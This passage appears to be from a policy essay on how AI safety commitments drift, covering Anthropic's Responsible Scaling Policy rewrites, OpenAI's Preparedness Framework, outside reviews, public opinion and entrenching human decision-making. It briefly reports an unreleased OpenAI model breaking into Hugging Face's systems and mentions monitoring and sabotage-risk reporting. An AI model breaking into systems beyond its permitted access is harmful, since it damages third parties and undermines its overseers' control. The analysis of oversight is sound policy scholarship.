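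The February 2026 rewrite was more important. Earlier versions had implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep a model's risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a delay in two situations involving models that could dramatically speed up research. Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it has not matched them. If several companies are level and one of them is careless, the policy requires no delay. Unfortunately, this may be the most likely situation, and it is the one in which people outside the industry would most want somebody to stop.

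Anthropic's main reason resembles the argument for automating weapons before a rival does. It says that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not noticing danger. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. American states had a similar incentive to keep their school tests easy.

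The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to any case where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a question of broken trust. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but came to prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They are perhaps too forgiving, because breaking the old promise would at least have embarrassed Anthropic.

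The timing is another reason for suspicion, because Anthropic removed the standard shortly before it might have had to meet it. On 10 February 2026 the company said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher. Reaching that threshold would have obliged it to show how it had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic did not abandon the subject, however, as it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

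The table shows the main changes at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, which published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

| Commitment | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate | Implied, with an exception for careless rivals (2023–2025) | Required only in two situations that depend on rivals (February 2026) | Looser and conditional |
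| Anthropic: protect models from theft by powerful states | Required for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry (February 2026) | Looser and conditional |
| Anthropic: report on overall risk | Separate reports on abilities and safeguards | Every three to six months, covering some unreleased models (February 2026) | Tighter |
| Anthropic: choice of outside reviewers | Company consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust (February 2026) | Trust must approve them (April 2026) | Tighter |
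| Anthropic: staff who see the full risk report | All with regular clearance (February 2026) | At least 200 (July 2026) | Looser |
| OpenAI: risks from persuasive AI | Part of the framework (2023) | Handled elsewhere (April 2025) | Looser |
| OpenAI: response to a careless rival | No stated exception (2023) | May adjust its requirements (April 2025) | Conditional |

OpenAI said in 2025 that it would deal with persuasion through other policies, including limits on political campaigning. It also said that before relaxing a requirement because of a rival, it would confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the decision. The new version of its *Preparedness Framework* still requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before a model with "High" capability is released, and requires them even during development for a model with "Critical" capability. But AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI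 rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the text doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so a breach is hard to show. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that the company had updated the document, but he objected that it no longer required tests of models adapted by further training. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025).

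The frameworks have had some practical effect. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said that it required stronger safeguards. The break-in may have influenced OpenAI as much as the written threshold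 did, and the company was rewriting the framework at the same time.

Anthropic has also held models back without a rule that clearly forced it to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in November 2026 the company delayed its latest model by six weeks because its defences against misuse were not good enough, and said it might wait longer. This is evidence that dropping the pause commitment did not make pauses impossible. But the public can't rely much on a delay that the company chooses and can end when it likes.

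### Goals that should not slip

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic says it will try not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is close to Meadows' first antidote, although the goals are not hard commitments. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic (2026) lists every change to the roadmap. In May, the company moved the deadline for two experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September, saying staff could do more good on another security goal. It later judged that it had broadly achieved both projects, though it had put less work into physical security than into the rest.

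It met another goal early by building an automated system to attack its own safeguards. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the system did better than human attackers who had competed for rewards, and in the other it did equally well.

In October Anthropic retired its main alignment goal, which concerned keeping its models' behaviour in line with their published principles. Part of the goal was an extra check on a sample of training data. Anthropic stopped running this check routinely because it had found nothing that other checks missed. That may be sensible, though testing the check on planted errors would have helped show whether it could detect a problem.

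The threshold for automated research has also changed. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July, version 3.4 clarified that overall progress has to speed up. If AI keeps progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that, AI has doubled the speed of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, and it wants to detect runaway acceleration instead. The change is reasonable, but it means that AI could take over much of the research from people without crossing the threshold.

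On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" rather than on current ones. The review shows that an outside body can disagree with the company in public. But Anthropic could redact anything confidential from it, and selects its own reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. These reviewers are therefore more independent than the old auditors in Gujarat, but less independent than those Duflo's team assigned at random.

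Some of these promises now have legal support. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets the state fine large developers that break their own published frameworks. It also requires them to give reasons for any major change, which makes quiet revisions harder. But the law may encourage companies to promise less, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties.

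### Does the public want people to decide?

Surveys suggest that it does, but few test this directly. The Swiss study that found falling acceptance of AI surveyed about 1,500 people before the release of ChatGPT and a similar number afterwards. Across the situations it described, the share who wanted people alone to make decisions rose from 18 to 26 percent. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, though most people still accepted some role for AI.

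In American surveys, opposition is stronger when AI would have the last word. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 adults whether employers should use AI in making a final hiring decision, and 71 percent were opposed and 7 percent in favour. Pew also asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then levelled off, standing at 50 percent among 5,023 adults in June 2025.

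People also say they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults, and 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, to developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. But slower development is a vague drawback for most people. Gallup did not ask whether they would wait an extra week for a loan so that a person could review it, and fewer might agree to that.

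Even very broad public support can fail to change the law. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks won only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Opponents cared more about the issue and were more likely to base their vote on it. A supermajority rule could protect a good standard, but in this case it stopped a popular one from passing.

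AI has become a more important political subject since then. Johnson describes a broad backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's political influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026. But voters rarely see how long a reviewer spent on their claim, so they are less likely to notice a rushed review than a data centre. Anger about electricity bills might help pass a general AI law without producing any pressure for better human review.

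### The case against binding later voters

Entrenchment lets today's majority overrule tomorrow's. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not restrict how the next one does. He worked out from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire by then. Few governments have gone that far, but the objection is serious. If voters in 2050 have good evidence that AI judges benefit claims better and more fairly, their grandparents' promise is a poor reason to stop them from using it.

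Knowledge about AI changes much faster than generations do. If a law had fixed Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would still have to run rushed tests every three months against thresholds that it now considers badly defined. Its revisions partly reflect slipping standards and partly reflect what people have learned, and an entrenched rule would have prevented both.

One answer is that some rules keep later voters' choices open. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justified letting them choose. A similar argument supports a rule that people must always be able to withdraw an AI system from a public function. Voters in 2050 could still use AI for nearly everything, and voters in 2060 could reverse that decision. The argument doesn't support reserving a fixed share of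 decisions for humans, because that would settle a question that later voters could safely reopen.

The rule has drawbacks that Mill's argument doesn't remove. Keeping trained staff for emergencies costs money every year that later voters might prefer to spend on hospitals. They might also decide, after careful thought, to hand over some power permanently, and the rule would stop them.

Sweden protects its constitution less strictly, in a way that may suit this problem better. Parliament can change the constitution by a simple majority, but it has to pass the same text twice with a general election in between. A third of the members therefore can't block a change forever, and a government can't make one quickly and unnoticed. A similar rule for a floor on human authority would make drift harder, because drift depends on people failing to notice, though a determined public could still lower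 the floor.

### Who would defend a floor or a benchmark?

A fixed floor attracts defenders if it creates jobs or rights. Pilots' unions fought to keep the third crew member, and reviewers' unions would presumably defend human review, even in offices where the reviewers had begun to add errors. Applicants and their lawyers would defend a right to sue. A floor also makes failure easy to explain, for example if an agency caught 52 percent of planted errors when the law required 60.

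Opponents can quietly weaken a numerical standard by changing what the number measures. They can make the errors planted to test reviewers easier to catch, shorten the list of serious decisions, or count a quick look as meaningful involvement. A ban on backsliding would need to cover these definitions as well as the number, while still allowing for growing caseloads.

A best-performance standard appeals to the organisations that set it, because they already comply and their rivals do not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies on this appeal in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but competition for scarce researchers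 could plausibly have this effect.

Anthropic's policy contains a best-performance standard. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, provided it can do so at comparable or lower cost. It does not have to delay a model in the meantime, and it decides for itself which costs are comparable.

The leaders' support is also less dependable than a legal right. A company that falls behind a benchmark may stop defending it, and a leader may lower its own practice, which also lowers any benchmark based on current practice. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will use its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs. A benchmark based on the best past result would not fall in this way, but somebody independent would have to keep the old results and publish them every year, even when nobody came close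 to matching them.
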